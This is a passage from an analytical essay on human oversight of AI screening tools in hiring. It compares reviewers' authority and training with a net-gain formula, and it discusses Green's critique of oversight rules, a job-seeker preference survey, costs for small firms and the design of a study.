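| | *f* = 2% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (*p* = 0.2, *d* = 0.3, *a* = 0.5) | +1.2 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Training (*d* = 0.45) | +2.7 | 0 | −4.5 |
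| Full authority alone (*a* = 1) | +2.4 | −3 | −12 |
| Full authority, time and information (*p* = 0.8, *d* = 0.6, *a* = 1) | +33.6 | +12 | −24 |

Full authority doubles the reviewer's net effect, whether that is a gain or a loss. The effect is a gain only if *d* is more than nine times *f*, because right rejections outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. At *f* = 10%, the reviewer with the most power, time and information does the most damage, because she acts on far more of her mistakes.

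Lowering *f* from 5% to 3% would help as much as raising *d* by 18 percentage points.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the search for bad outputs as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and her readiness to object. If training only makes her readier to object, *d* and *f* rise together. In the theory's standard model, raising *d* from 30% to 45% this way would raise *f* from 5% to about 11%, and the net loss would grow from 1.5 to about 5. Training breaks even in the table only because the example assumes that it improves her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

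A better tool can also turn a useful overseer into a harmful one. If the new transcription program cuts the wrong rejections from 100 to 50, the reviewer with authority, time and information goes from a gain of 12 to a loss of 14, assuming her *d* and *f* stay the same. She has fewer errors to find and more right rejections to misjudge. Green makes the related point that institutions adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people do, then ask those same people to check them. An employer that upgrades its software should therefore test its reviewers again.

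The formula also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If a mistaken override leads only to an unnecessary interview, an employer might consider one wrong rejection as bad as three mistaken overrides. The original reviewer would then do more good than harm at *f* = 5%, and full authority would double the benefit. But if the firm has only five interview slots, each mistaken override may take a place from a qualified applicant, which makes the two mistakes closer in severity.

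Results also improve if the reviewer selects files the tool is more likely to have got wrong, instead of choosing at random. Suppose 200 of the rejected applicants had poor audio, and the tool was wrong about 60 of them. If the original reviewer reads only files from this group of 200, she goes from a net loss of 1.5 to a net gain of 5.5, with no extra training, time or authority.

### Green's objection to relying on overseers

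Green's broader objection would apply even to an overseer with excellent judgement. He reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that such rules can make people feel safe about systems that no government should use, and can shift blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it.

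One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put such a system into use.

Austria's public employment service similarly used human review to defend its algorithm. It promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. A hiring vendor could advertise its scores as fairer than recruiters' judgement, then respond to a complaint by saying that a recruiter made the final decision.

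Correcting individual errors also doesn't fix a system whose purpose is unfair. Suppose a warehouse sets a speed target that only the youngest pickers can meet. An overseer could catch every broken scanner and still leave the target in place. Her corrections might make the target harder to challenge, because the employer could show that every warning was based on accurate data.

Green wants an agency to show in writing that a system is suitable for a decision before using it. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances, and the less reliable the algorithm is, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. In hiring, software might reasonably check whether a driver holds the required licence, but deciding whether to dismiss someone after several slow weeks requires much more judgement.

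The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the system. Green suggests testing it with members of the public, then with the professionals who will use it, and monitoring their overrides afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case before the system went into use. His model is a 2018 rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

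### How strong is the objection?

The objection is strongest against rules that require a person to take part but set no conditions for doing the job well. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, defends human oversight as a necessary safeguard but warns that it may become an "illusion of control" unless the conditions for doing it properly are explicit. It recommends replacing after-the-fact approval with stress tests and controls built into an organisation's structure. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that adding a person doesn't in itself improve outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

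These proposals are compatible with appointing overseers, and Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. He wants the institution to prove that oversight works before relying on it, which an employer could do with the planted errors described earlier.

Green's approval process is harder to transfer to a private firm, which doesn't answer to a city council. A union or works council could review the employer's case, but many firms have neither. An employer that approves its own justification has the same incentive to overlook problems as one that appoints a powerless overseer, so the process might also give false reassurance.

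Human involvement may also have value beyond correcting errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. The systems differed in how often they wrongly rejected qualified people, whether a person made the final decision, and what applicants could do about a rejection.

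| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A person makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| Applicants can appeal to a person | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

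People valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants may value some procedures partly as a sign of respect, though they may also doubt that an appeal would work in a system that makes many mistakes. The net-gain formula above leaves out any value a procedure has as a sign of respect.

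This gives employers a reason to involve people even when the net gain is zero, but it also supports part of Green's objection. Participants chose between descriptions that didn't state how well the human decision-maker did the job. They preferred having AI advise and a person decide over having AI screen applicants first, but only by three percentage points. Yet when AI screens first, the applications it screens out never reach a person. If real applicants are as easily reassured, an employer could win their approval with a reviewer who never sees most of the people the software turns down.

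The objection does not favour general training either. An employer defending a bad tool can point to a completed AI course as easily as to a named overseer, and the course gives even fewer people the means to do anything about the tool.

### Do the two safeguards compete for money?

Gaube and colleagues list effort and economic cost among the factors that determine whether an overseer can realistically intervene, but they don't estimate either. Working time is probably the largest cost of both safeguards, since some general courses are free.

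In a firm with 200 employees, an hour-long course for everyone takes 200 hours, enough time for a reviewer to examine 1,200 rejections at ten minutes each. In the worked example, a reviewer with full authority and better information would make 18 more right decisions across those files at *f* = 5%. The course could still be the better use of the time if it led to even one important report. The faulty transcription module in the earlier example wrongly rejected 50 people a day, so stopping it one day sooner would help more applicants than the 1,200 reviews.

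The staff time needed for training depends on the number of employees, while the time needed for review depends on the number of applicants or proposed dismissals. A recruitment agency with 20 employees and 100,000 applicants could train everyone in 20 hours but could never read every rejection. A factory with 5,000 workers that hires ten people a year could review its hiring decisions easily, but training everyone would take much longer.

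From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers in the EU to have both safeguards for the high-risk systems it covers. They can still decide how much to spend on each beyond the minimum.

Spending on one can also make the other more valuable. In the worked example, training that raised *d* from 30% to 45% added 1.5 right decisions when the reviewer examined 20% of the files and half of her judgements took effect. If she had full authority and examined 80% of the files, the same training would add 12. That would only offset a loss of 12, however, so she would need a further improvement, such as information that raises *d* to 60%, to reach the gain of 12 in the table.

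Overseers need training to use their authority well, so the claim that the money should go to overseers rather than training is too simple. An hour spent on the errors of the tool they oversee would probably help them more than an hour on AI in general, and it would take nobody else's time.

### Small employers

Small firms have fewer files to review, so oversight may take them less time than expected, but it can also use up most of the time the software saves. Suppose a firm with 12 employees gets 300 applications a year, and its software rejects 240 of them. At ten minutes each, checking every rejection properly takes 40 hours, while reading all 300 applications without the software would take 50. The software therefore saves at most ten hours a year, and the firm has to pay for the licence, so it may be better off without it.

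If the firm keeps the tool and reads a fifth of the rejections, it spends eight hours a year on review and leaves the other 192 cases to the software alone.

Separating the roles is harder. In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, one person can fill several roles, and in a small firm the owner might buy the tool, use its scores and decide when to stop it. No manager will block her overrides and no committee will delay a halt, but nobody will notice if she judges applicants poorly or ignores a fault because she chose the software. A colleague could judge a few applicants' files a year without seeing the scores, and the two could then compare decisions.

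General and specific training are also less distinct in a small firm. If only the owner and an office manager handle applications, giving each of them two hours of practice on the tool's known errors would take four hours of staff time. An hour-long general course for all 12 employees would take 12 hours. The owner could spend the eight hours saved on reviewing rejections, and tell the other ten employees in a few minutes which uses of AI to report to her.

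A small firm can't run the tests that Green proposes, because it has too few applicants to measure *d* and *f* reliably. The vendor would have to run them with recruiters from many customers. It would also have to publish both rates, because catching more errors doesn't help a customer if *f* rises too far.

### What a direct comparison would require

Researchers could compare the two safeguards by randomly assigning reviewers to four groups. One group would take a general AI course, another would get authority, time and information about the tool, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. All of them would judge the same files, for which the researchers had established the right answers beforehand. A fifth group with extra time but no authority would help show which part of the overseer's role affected the results.

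Such an experiment would have to measure *f* as carefully as *d*, which takes many more files. The researchers would need about 160 judgements of wrong rejections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *d* from 30% to 45%. They would need about 1,500 judgements of right rejections in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in *f* from 5% to 3%. Both numbers would be higher if each reviewer judged many files, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. A smaller study could correctly report that training or authority helped people catch more errors, but miss a rise in harmful overrides that cancelled the benefit.
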